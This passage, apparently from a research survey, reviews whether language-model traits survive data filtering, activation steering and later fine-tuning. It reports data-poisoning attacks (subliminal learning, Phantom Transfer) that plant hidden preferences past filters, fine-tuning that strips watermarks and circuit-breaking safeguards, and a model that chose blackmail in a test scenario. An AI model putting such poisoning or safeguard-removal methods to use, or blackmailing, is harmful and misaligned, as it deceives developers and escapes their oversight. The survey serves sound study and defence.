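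The researchers also tested cues present in all the training data. In one task, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which in every training example also matched a gender stereotype about a profession. In another, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to learn to ignore one. When the test data reversed the cues, ordinary fine-tuning usually produced the wrong generalisation. In some cases CAFT raised accuracy from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

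CAFT failed when the two questions concerned subject–verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers couldn't separate two closely related concepts. The model may also find another way to use the unwanted concept, or learn a different unwanted rule that nobody thought to block. Researchers using persona vectors, which are activation directions for character traits, get a similar result by doing the opposite. They add the unwanted direction during training so that the weights don't have to change to produce the trait.

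### Removing the examples that show a trait

If a trait comes from particular examples, deleting them should remove it. Rosser and Lee tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They started from the model after midtraining and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data its developers had used to make it an assistant. To save computation, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

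They chose seven behaviours that were stronger after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning politically liberal
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They scored every example for its likely contribution to each behaviour. The scores came from another language model's judgement of the text, a classifier on OLMo's activations, comparisons of changes in activations, or estimates of the example's influence based on the training gradients. They then deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, repeated the training, and compared the result with that of deleting the same number at random.

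For most behaviours, targeted deletion worked no better than random deletion. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" near a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting the top 10% of examples did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. Refusal was the clear exception. Deleting the top examples reduced it, and adding such examples to a training set of programming problems brought it back.

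Deleting the top 10% may still have left some explicit examples of the trait in the data, because the language-model judge had instructions to look for indirect influences, such as deference and hedging, and not just for the behaviour itself.

The test on bold type came closer to a universal absence, because the markers are easy to find. Rosser and Lee report that they stripped every double asterisk, the code for bold, from "the training data" and that the share of answers with bold type did not fall. It is unclear how much data this covered. A commenter on the post says only the programming examples were stripped, and found in a quick replication that removing bold from "the right data" did help. The commenter also couldn't reproduce the original rise in bold answers from 29% before fine-tuning to 96% after it, and measured 69% for the starting model. The questions may have differed, and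 the commenter warned that the replication could contain subtle errors. Nobody removed bold from the data used in OLMo's earlier training stages, so the model's full training data was never free of it.

The filtering methods did work when the trait had a known source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to delete 6,000 examples and trained again.

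| How they chose the 6,000 deletions | Bad examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

This rules out the simplest explanation for the failures, that the methods can't find harmful examples at all. But the bad examples here all came from one dataset about one subject, so they are much easier to recognise than whatever makes an assistant present both sides of a question.

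Bhalla and colleagues saw a similar difference when they planted five traits, including cheerfulness and overconfidence, in 5% of the data for Llama-3.1-8B. Inoculation, activation steering during training and changes to the reward reduced the traits fairly consistently. Deleting the tokens that expressed a trait worked less reliably when the trait was broad and diffuse.

### Traits from an earlier stage

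One explanation for the OLMo results is that fine-tuning only brought out behaviour the model had already learned. Besides instructions and worked reasoning, OLMo's midtraining data contained an earlier set of assistant conversations, some of which the developers reused for fine-tuning. When Rosser and Lee started the midtrained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model. Adding this word and keeping only usable answers closed the whole gap between the two models for some behaviours, but not for bold type, refusal or validating feelings.

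They also repeated two of the filtering tests on a version of OLMo from before midtraining. If midtraining were the whole explanation, deletion should have worked well on that version. It worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected. These models only roughly approximated a finished assistant. The version they fine-tuned after midtraining gave usable answers in 49% of tests, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model.

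The training stages that shape a model's traits may differ between models. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, most safety-relevant traits in Gemini seem to come from pretraining combined with fine-tuning on example answers, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

### A whole character at once

A second explanation is that a model learns traits in bundles. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning may make the model settle on one assistant character, along with habits that the examples never show. In support of this, Rosser and Lee found that training on programming problems alone still made OLMo lean liberal and present both sides. But bold type and validation of feelings were less common than with the full data, and refusal did not increase.

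Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a more controlled test, which fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data and varied only the source of the answers. The model trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed doubt that the year was 2026 and sometimes chose blackmail in a contrived scenario. Both traits largely disappeared when the training used OLMo's original answers, which came from two other companies' models.

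For 734 prompts, at least one model's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with OLMo's on these prompts alone removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Doing the same with 540 prompts that involved role-play gave similar results for blackmail.

Deleting examples that show a trait leaves the model with no example of how to answer those prompts, so it can fall back on patterns in the rest of the data. Replacing the answers gives it examples of an alternative, which influence the model more than the trait's absence from the data does.

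Google DeepMind's researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining examples implied a whole character or contained milder versions of the trait. They did find evidence against a single "Gemini" character that includes every trait. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended much more on the choice of prompts than on which model wrote the answers.

### Signals in harmless-looking text

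The third explanation is that the signal is spread thinly through text that looks harmless. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with open models. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. Software discards any output containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A "student" model, which never sees the instruction, is then fine-tuned on 10,000 of these lists. In some cases, it names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before.

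The training outputs all contain only numbers, but the student model doesn't answer questions about animals with numbers. It does pick up a preference that no reader could find in the lists.

The effect depends on narrow conditions. It seems to require the teacher and student to start as the same model, since a Qwen student trained on numbers generated by GPT-4o showed almost no effect. It also depends on LoRA's rank, which sets how many weights the method trains. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

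The system prompt usually has to match too. At rank 32, a student model trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. When tested without that prompt, it named the wolf in only 12.9%. These results explain the effect only in open models. Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

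Subliminal learning in this strict form can't easily explain the OLMo results, because other models wrote OLMo's training answers. A related attack does not have this restriction. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues gave a teacher model secret instructions to favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to 52,000 everyday prompts. They discarded every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which a language model detected any favourable sentiment in three separate checks.

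After training on the remaining answers, students from several model families still began to name the target as their favourite, while students trained on ordinary short answers almost never did. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, named Ronald Reagan in 74% of tests after training on text from Google's Gemma 3. The strength of the effect varied a lot. Qwen3 14B, trained on the same kind of data, chose Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%.

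Filters built with exact knowledge of how the attack worked caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped more, but unevenly. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 44% of tests after paraphrasing, compared with 64% when the researchers only deleted a random tenth of the data. GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan in 24% of tests, down from 78%. A classifier trained on real poisoned examples stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

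In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher. When Draganov and colleagues diluted this data, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Open-ended prompts also worked much better than prompts with few possible answers. Both results fit a signal that builds up from small word choices. One answer that the judge removed from the UK dataset began "Oh, love, how dreadful", and another listed "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags". Human reviewers might notice such hints across many examples, but the researchers did not test this.

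Draganov and colleagues tested whether showing the preference openly would transfer it better. They steered a teacher's activations towards the target while it wrote and left the text unfiltered, so the preference was plain to see. In most settings, students trained on this text named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time. The researchers couldn't explain why hiding the preference worked better.

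## Can steering at inference time remove the property?

Activation steering can change a model's mood, style or apparent character without changing its weights. The usual method compares examples with and without a property to find the direction inside the model that controls it. If every training document has the property, comparing those documents can't reveal which direction would remove it. Some universal properties may therefore be hard to remove by steering, but they aren't guaranteed to remain. For example, researchers have made game-playing models favour illegal moves by editing the models' internal representation of the board.

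### How steering works

A transformer carries a list of numbers, its activations, from layer to layer for each token. The usual way to steer them has three steps:

1. Run the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as cheerful and gloomy reviews, and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, v.
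3. While the model generates, replace each activation h at that layer with h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction to steer towards positive sentiment. Another option is to project v out, as CAFT does during fine-tuning. This removes only the part of the activation that lies along v.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, one for mood and one for formality. Cheerful texts average (3, 1) and gloomy texts average (−1, 1), so v, the difference between them, is (4, 0). Partway through a fairly cheerful, formal review, the activation is (2, 3). The next word will be "delightful" or "dreadful", and the score for "delightful" exceeds the score for "dreadful" by the mood number, which is 2 here. Softmax gives "delightful" a probability of 88%. Subtracting v changes the activation to (−2, 3)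 and lowers the probability to 12%. Projecting v out instead changes the activation to (0, 3) and the probability to 50%.

Formality stays at 3 in both cases because the two sets of texts were equally formal. If the cheerful texts had averaged (3, 0), v would be (4, −1), and subtracting it would make the review more formal as well as gloomier.

### When the property never varied

If every training review were cheerful, the model could score "delightful" 4 points higher than "dreadful" regardless of the activations, giving "delightful" a 98% probability in a choice between the two. The activations would then have no number for mood, and steering along any difference between training reviews would change something other than mood.

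Alternatively, every activation could have a mood of 4. Subtracting (4, 0) would remove the cheerfulness, but comparing training reviews wouldn't reveal that direction, because they all have the same mood. Averaging the activations wouldn't isolate it either, because the average also reflects everything else the reviews share, such as being in English.

Training also gives the model no reason to represent a difference that never occurs. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, work this out for truth. Each of their training sequences pairs two subjects with an attribute each, such as France with Paris and Churchill with British. In a share ρ of sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that notices a false first pair can therefore predict the second attribute better. If there are very many possible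 attributes, this lowers the loss on that attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 nats when half the sequences are true, 0.056 when 99% are, 0.008 when 99.9% are, and zero when all are.

In the experiments, small transformers memorised the facts quickly and only later came to represent true and false sequences differently. A linear classifier could eventually use the activations to distinguish true sequences from false ones even when 99.9% of the training sequences were true, but not when all of them were.

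But a simpler version of the model, with attention fixed to average over all earlier tokens, did separate true from false after training on true sequences alone. The averaging combined each stated attribute with the one the model had memorised, so a mismatch showed up in the activations. When the attention was learned instead, the model attended only to the current subject, and the earlier subject and attribute had no effect. A model can thus represent a contrast that its data never contained, but only as a by-product of how it computes something else. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a classifier could read truth from these small models, not whether steering could make them produce falsehoods.

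The texts used to find v also don't have to come from the training data. Someone could record the always-cheerful model's activations on gloomy reviews. The resulting vector might represent unfamiliar wording rather than gloom, though, and the model might be unable to turn it into gloomy writing.

Steering also gives the later layers activations unlike any they received in training, and the training loss doesn't limit how those layers respond. Steering strongly enough in almost any direction can reduce the output to nonsense, which would break a property such as correct spelling. A property is therefore not guaranteed to survive steering, even if the model has no direction suited to removing it. A more demanding test is whether steering can produce fluent text that lacks the property.

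### Toxic training data made toxicity easier to steer away

How often a trait appears in the pretraining data affects how well steering can control it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus text from the forum 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

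They expected superposition, the overlap between directions that also affects the taxi model, to be worst for rare concepts. In a toy transformer that had to represent twelve patterns in four dimensions, the direction for a rare pattern overlapped heavily with another direction, and the overlap shrank as the pattern became more common.

To look for the same effect in the OLMo models, the researchers used 8,960 texts that people had labelled as toxic or not. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none, but the 25% model had more heads whose classifiers were highly accurate. Those heads matter most because the researchers steered only the 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

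The table compares the model without 4chan data to the one with 10%. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the last column gives the loss on ordinary web text in nats per token.

| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
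| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it. With steering, it was less toxic at every strength. On ToxiGen, weak steering of the 4chan model worked better than strong steering of the other model, and it raised the loss by 0.03 nats, compared with 0.28. Strong steering of the 4chan model raised the loss by 0.61 nats. With more than 10% 4chan data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan data.

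If this trend continued down to a model that had never seen toxic text, steering would be even cruder. But the experiment didn't include such a model. The filtered web text still contained a little toxicity, and the model trained on it still produced toxic text. Li and colleagues also tested steering only away from toxicity, whereas removing the property "not toxic" would mean steering towards it. Both use the same vector, so a poorly separated direction should hinder both.

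Facts also seem to need a minimum number of examples. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. It tested whether a simple linear formula could turn a subject's activations into the right answer, and whether editing those activations could change the answer to another subject's. The edits worked at least 90% of the time on average once a relation's subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, and about 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. These are correlations, and some relations reached 90% with fewer examples.

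### Breaking a rule through something that varies

Some universal properties depend on things that vary in the data, and steering can change those things instead. A model trained only on legal games has no examples of illegal moves to contrast with legal ones. But the board changes after every move, so the model can learn a direction for what is on each square.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a model of this kind, which learned the board game Othello from random legal moves and predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), researchers edited the activations that represent the board in an Othello model. The model then gave higher scores to moves that were illegal on the real board but legal on the edited one.

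*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports a similar test with chess. The researchers erased a piece from the model's internal board by subtracting that piece's direction from the activations. The model then sometimes moved another piece onto that square, which was still occupied on the real board.

These models still followed the rules but applied them to the wrong board. Beckmann and colleagues' edits to the taxi model likewise produced turns that suited a different intersection.

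Truth is probably vulnerable for the same reason. Merullo and colleagues give the example of editing the activations for Miles Davis so that the model says he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. A model trained only on true statements would also need to distinguish musicians and instruments, so the same edit could make it state a fluent falsehood without anyone having to find a direction for falsehood. But a cheerful tone doesn't have to match anything else in the text, so there may be no other feature that could be edited to remove it.

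### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply steering to character traits such as malice or flattery. To find a vector, they prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite. Another model scores the responses, and they keep only those that are coherent and show what the prompt asked for. The persona vector is the difference between the first model's average activations for the two groups of responses.

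This procedure works only if the model can already show the unwanted trait on request. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied it to 17 versions of OLMo 3 saved during pretraining. For some of the earliest, they couldn't build a vector because the output was incoherent or didn't show the trait. A model that had never seen a trait might fail at the same step, however much training it had.

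The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The malice vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining. The early vectors pointed in quite different directions from the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction), but they still steered the finished assistant.

Post-training therefore reduced traits such as malice without removing the directions that produce them. If a trait is absent only from the post-training data, that offers little protection against steering, because the model may have learned it in pretraining.

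Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning that trait. Bhalla and colleagues point out that steering against a wanted trait during fine-tuning can make the model learn it more strongly, because the steering makes the training examples less likely under the model.

A follow-up experiment compared steering during training with steering afterwards. Researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6% to 93%, but it became more likely to hallucinate. Steering against hallucination after training returned hallucination to its original level, but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and damaged the model's general knowledge. Adding the hallucination vector during training reduced hallucination as much, but kept accuracy at 79% with little loss of general knowledge.

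The researchers also tried steering during training on correct medical advice, which doesn't teach bad traits. It barely affected general knowledge there either.

### How reliable steering is in practice

Steering is often imprecise even for concepts that were common in the training data. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested many methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts in each of four test sets. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for showing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating reduces it sharply.

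| Method | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.62 |
| Best steering method, with a trained vector | 0.54 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.10 |

The last two methods were among the best at detecting whether a text contained a concept. A direction that separates two kinds of text may therefore do little to make the model write either kind. With every method, stronger steering also made the model worse at following instructions.

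One explanation, from Billa (2026) in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, is that steering by a difference of averages works when the model's output layer can already read the concept from the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the probability of a chosen continent by up to 77 percentage points, but the gain was typically below one point for concepts that depend on whether a number is odd or even. Billa concludes that no steering method will work if even a small trained network can't extract the concept from the activations.

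Steering works better when the vector is trained directly. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, which learns a vector from 72 pairs of responses with and without a concept. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, RePS scored 1.27 for adding concepts and 1.03 for suppressing concepts that the user had asked for, while prompting scored 1.55 and 1.26. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) matched prompting by training a second network to produce a vector from a written description.

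A trained vector doesn't depend on a contrast in the original data, because the new examples supply one. Someone could use such a vector to steer against a universal property, but this would be close to fine-tuning, except that it trains a single vector instead of the model's weights.

Results also vary between concepts, prompts and models. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that reasonable changes to the prompt made steering fail for several concepts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) links reliability to how clearly the two sets of activations separate, which fits Li and colleagues' result. Steering can also degrade unrelated text. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), standard steering against the concept "banana" drastically changed the continuation of a prompt unrelated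 to bananas. Steering only where the concept appeared in the activations largely avoided this.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have steered a full-size language model against a property that all its pretraining data shared. The board-game edits come closest, but they involve small models and a rule that depends on the board. It is still unknown whether steering can remove a shared style, sentiment or character.

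Researchers could test this on a small scale by pretraining one model on synthetic stories in which every character is polite, and another on the same stories with a rude character in 1% of them. They would then run both models on the same polite and rude dialogues to compute a steering vector for each model, and count how many fluent stories with rude characters each model produced at several steering strengths.

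Researchers would also need to steer with vectors of the same length computed from randomly labelled dialogues. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses controls like this to check whether an effect comes from the intended direction. If the random vectors produced as much rudeness as the rudeness vector, the cause would be general disruption.

If only the second model became fluently rude, that would support the argument that steering needs a contrast in the training data. If both did, the first model must have derived rudeness from other material, such as scenes of anger or conflict. Prompting alone couldn't show whether a model lacks the ability to be rude. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and Lee, 2024) found in experiments on toy data that editing a model's internal state could bring out abilities that ordinary prompts could not yet elicit.

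## Can later fine-tuning remove the property?

Later fine-tuning can usually remove a property, even if nobody chose the new data for that purpose. This takes less training when the model already has the abilities it needs to violate the property. For example, it can drop a watermark or a polite tone using abilities it already has, but someone must supply facts it never learned before it can state them.

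### Why training on something else can erase a property

Fine-tuning changes the weights to lower a loss computed only on the new data. If a change makes the new examples more likely but weakens an old property, training makes the change anyway. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting. For example, Zucchet and colleagues' model lost its accuracy on one invented population while it trained on correct biographies of another.

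New examples that have the property help preserve it, and examples that lack it tend to weaken it. Much new data does neither. For example, chemistry articles contain almost no evidence about how an assistant should treat its users, so training on them does not directly favor ruder or more polite responses. The model's politeness can still change if it depends on weights that the chemistry training alters.

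### How a model learns a text watermark

Text watermarks offer the cleanest measurements of this kind of loss, because software can count exactly how much of the property remains. The green-list watermark works while a model generates text:

1. A secret key and the previous token determine a random-looking part of the vocabulary, the green list. It often contains a quarter of all tokens.
2. Software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token before applying softmax.
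3. It draws the next token as usual, then makes a new green list for the following step.

Suppose four tokens each have a probability of 25% and one of them is green. A bonus of 2 raises the green token's probability to 71%. If one token is already almost certain, the bonus hardly changes the probabilities, so the text stays readable.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 50 would be green by chance. A count of 80 would be almost five standard deviations higher, and a count at least that high happens by chance in only about two in a million texts.

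This method fails when a company releases a model's weights, because users can run the model without the watermarking software. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, therefore asked whether a model could learn to produce the watermark by itself. They generated 640,000 samples of 256 tokens each using Llama 2 7B with the watermarking software, then trained another copy of the model on those samples with the ordinary next-token loss. The copy never had access to the key.

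How well the model learned the watermark depended on the rule used to choose the green lists. The table gives the median p-value of the generated texts. A p-value is the probability that a signal at least as strong would arise by chance. Unwatermarked text has a median p-value of 0.5.

| What determines the green list | With watermarking software | Copy trained on watermarked text |
|---|---|---|
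| Nothing (one fixed list) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The previous token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The previous two tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |

In all three cases, every training sample came from the watermarking software. But Llama 2's 32,000 tokens form about a billion possible pairs, and the samples contained only 164 million tokens, so the copy's training data didn't cover most of the lists in the last row. As with hidden fingerprints in images, the model reproduced the watermark only when the pattern was simple enough to learn from the data.

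### How ordinary text wears a watermark away

When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked models on ordinary web text, the watermark disappeared. The models they tested had learned from the watermarking system's probabilities rather than its samples.

Fine-tuning on ordinary text tends to weaken a watermark because only about a quarter of that text's tokens are green, so a model that favours green tokens predicts it less well. Adding a bonus of 2 to the logits of green tokens can increase the loss by up to 0.45 nats per token, and training can remove this extra loss by shrinking the bonus.

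*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) measures how quickly this happens by fine-tuning watermarked models for 1,000 steps on web text. It sets the detector to flag about 1% of unwatermarked texts and measures the share of watermarked texts the detector catches.

| Watermark | OLMoE, before | OLMoE, after | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, before | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned green list | 90.1% | 17.2% | 85.8% | 18.6% |
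| GaussMark | 88.1% | 38.5% | 86.3% | 37.2% |
| WoE | 95.3% | 60.4% | 91.6% | 65.5% |

GaussMark adds random noise to some of the weights. WoE, the researchers' own design, is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The developer secretly chooses three experts and trains them to favour green tokens. To check a text, the developer runs it through a private copy of the model, finds where those experts were active and counts the green tokens that follow.

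WoE may last longer because only about a third of tokens pass through the chosen experts, so fine-tuning on ordinary text weakens the watermark less often. Most of the decline came in the first 500 steps, after which detection levelled off. The watermark also passed to another model through text alone. After a Llama 3 8B model trained on 40,000 WoE-watermarked texts, the detector identified its text as watermarked 79–81% of the time.

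A watermark can survive changes to the model's weights. Developers often round weights to fewer digits to save memory, and rounding to eight bits reduced detection of WoE by at most 2.7 percentage points. Rounding changes every weight slightly but, unlike training on ordinary text, doesn't consistently make the green tokens less likely.

### The kind of new data matters

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) puts the watermark in the model's output layer, where the context selects a mixture of several green lists. This watermark and three older ones faded over 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on about 60 million tokens of web text, though OpenStamp's faded least.

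They also fine-tuned the watermarked models on instructions and replies, as many users of open models do. The detector again had a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Watermark in Llama 2 7B | Detected in news-style text | Detected in replies to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned green list | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Unremovable | 97% | 71% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |

Unremovable gives each token a fixed random bonus or penalty in the output layer. It also faded when the researchers trained on web text. After the instruction training, the learned green list had nearly vanished from an assistant's replies to users, but a developer who tested only news articles would have concluded that it had survived almost intact.

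In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) also found that fine-tuning weakened the watermark most within the fine-tuning domain. After they fine-tuned a watermarked Llama 3.1 8B model on German or mathematics, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% within that domain and to 28–40% elsewhere.

Scharff and colleagues mainly study merging, in which users average the weights of two or more models to combine their skills. Averaging a watermarked model with an unwatermarked one dilutes the watermark, and averaging fine-tuned versions of the watermarked model can also remove it. To help the watermark survive, they simulate a merge at every training step. They temporarily average the watermarked model with the unwatermarked original, measure how well the average produces the watermark, and adjust the watermarked model to improve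 the result.

With one common merging method, this training raised watermark detection after merging by 25 percentage points on average, and by 51 in the best case. Before merging, the watermark was no easier to detect than one from standard training. Merging versions fine-tuned on German and on mathematics produced a stronger watermark than either had alone, so the weights still held part of the watermark that fine-tuning had hidden.

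These results do not guarantee that the property stays detectable after a model is modified. Each design lasts longer under the changes its developers tested, but none has a proven limit on how much a given amount of training can reduce detection.

### Knowledge that was never in the data

Gaps in a model's knowledge survive fine-tuning much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents on areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of midtraining documents.

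They tested the models on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. When the models had to score each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. They did somewhat better when they saw all the options together, which can give away the answer. Filtering had no noticeable effect on unrelated abilities.

The researchers then trained the models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models still substantially resisted learning it. Safeguards that developers add in post-training have typically failed within a few hundred steps, and the filtered models' resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of the post-training safeguards in the study.

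However, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data, so a longer run could well restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more. They expect finding enough good text on the subject to be the bigger obstacle.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore any of the missing knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights, where a small change could make it usable again. The filtered models had little of that knowledge to recover, and the articles didn't supply it.

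However, the filtered models can still write about things they don't know if the prompt supplies the information. When a prompt included a passage with the answer, they used it well, much as talkie used the Python examples in its prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood further training on the subject together with passages in the prompt.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the effect by including documents with deliberate errors about the subject in the midtraining data. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on these documents often raised their scores. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess some answers.

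### Do models drift back to their pretraining?

If a tendency comes from post-training, further training may return the model to its earlier behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity and argue that it results from the difference in size between the pre-training and post-training datasets.

One paper treats a language model as a way of compressing data. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a lower loss means a smaller file. The paper then considers a model that compresses three datasets together: a large one for pretraining, a small one for alignment (examples of the behaviour developers want), and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning.

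As the dataset used for later fine-tuning grows, the model compresses the pretraining and alignment datasets less well. Under the theory's assumptions, compression of each dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to its size. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, compression of the alignment data worsens 1,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

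In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved each model at three points. They then trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones, and later versions on the replies of earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower for later versions trained on earlier versions' replies, though sometimes barely (0.1719 against 0.1721). They conclude that moving a model back towards pretraining is easier than moving it away.

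In another set of experiments, they trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on more positive reviews started with a more positive tone, but they lost it faster and ended up less positive than the models trained on fewer. The same happened with safe and unsafe replies. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in versions of the same model with more pretraining.

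These experiments don't establish that models drift back by themselves. In the first set, the two directions used different replies, so a lower loss could mean only that the earlier versions' replies were easier to predict. The second set used data with the opposite trait, so the models may have learned that trait from the new examples. Fine-tuning on neutral text, such as chemistry articles, would be a fairer test.

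A simpler explanation for the faster fall after more positive training is that a model that has seen 10,000 positive reviews gives a negative one a very low probability, and the high loss makes training change the model faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on elasticity, likewise attributes the strongest pull to examples that differ most from the aligned model's predictions. The high loss would explain the speed of the fall, but not why the models with the most positive training ended up lowest.

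The theorem also has gaps. It describes a model that fits all three datasets together, whereas fine-tuning happens after training on the other two has ended. It also assumes that the data follows a particular statistical pattern, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. They have not tested elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment.

If the theory is right, a tendency shared by all the pretraining data should be very hard to remove, because pretraining uses the largest dataset. That possibility is part of the appeal of alignment pretraining.

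### When the model first sees the data

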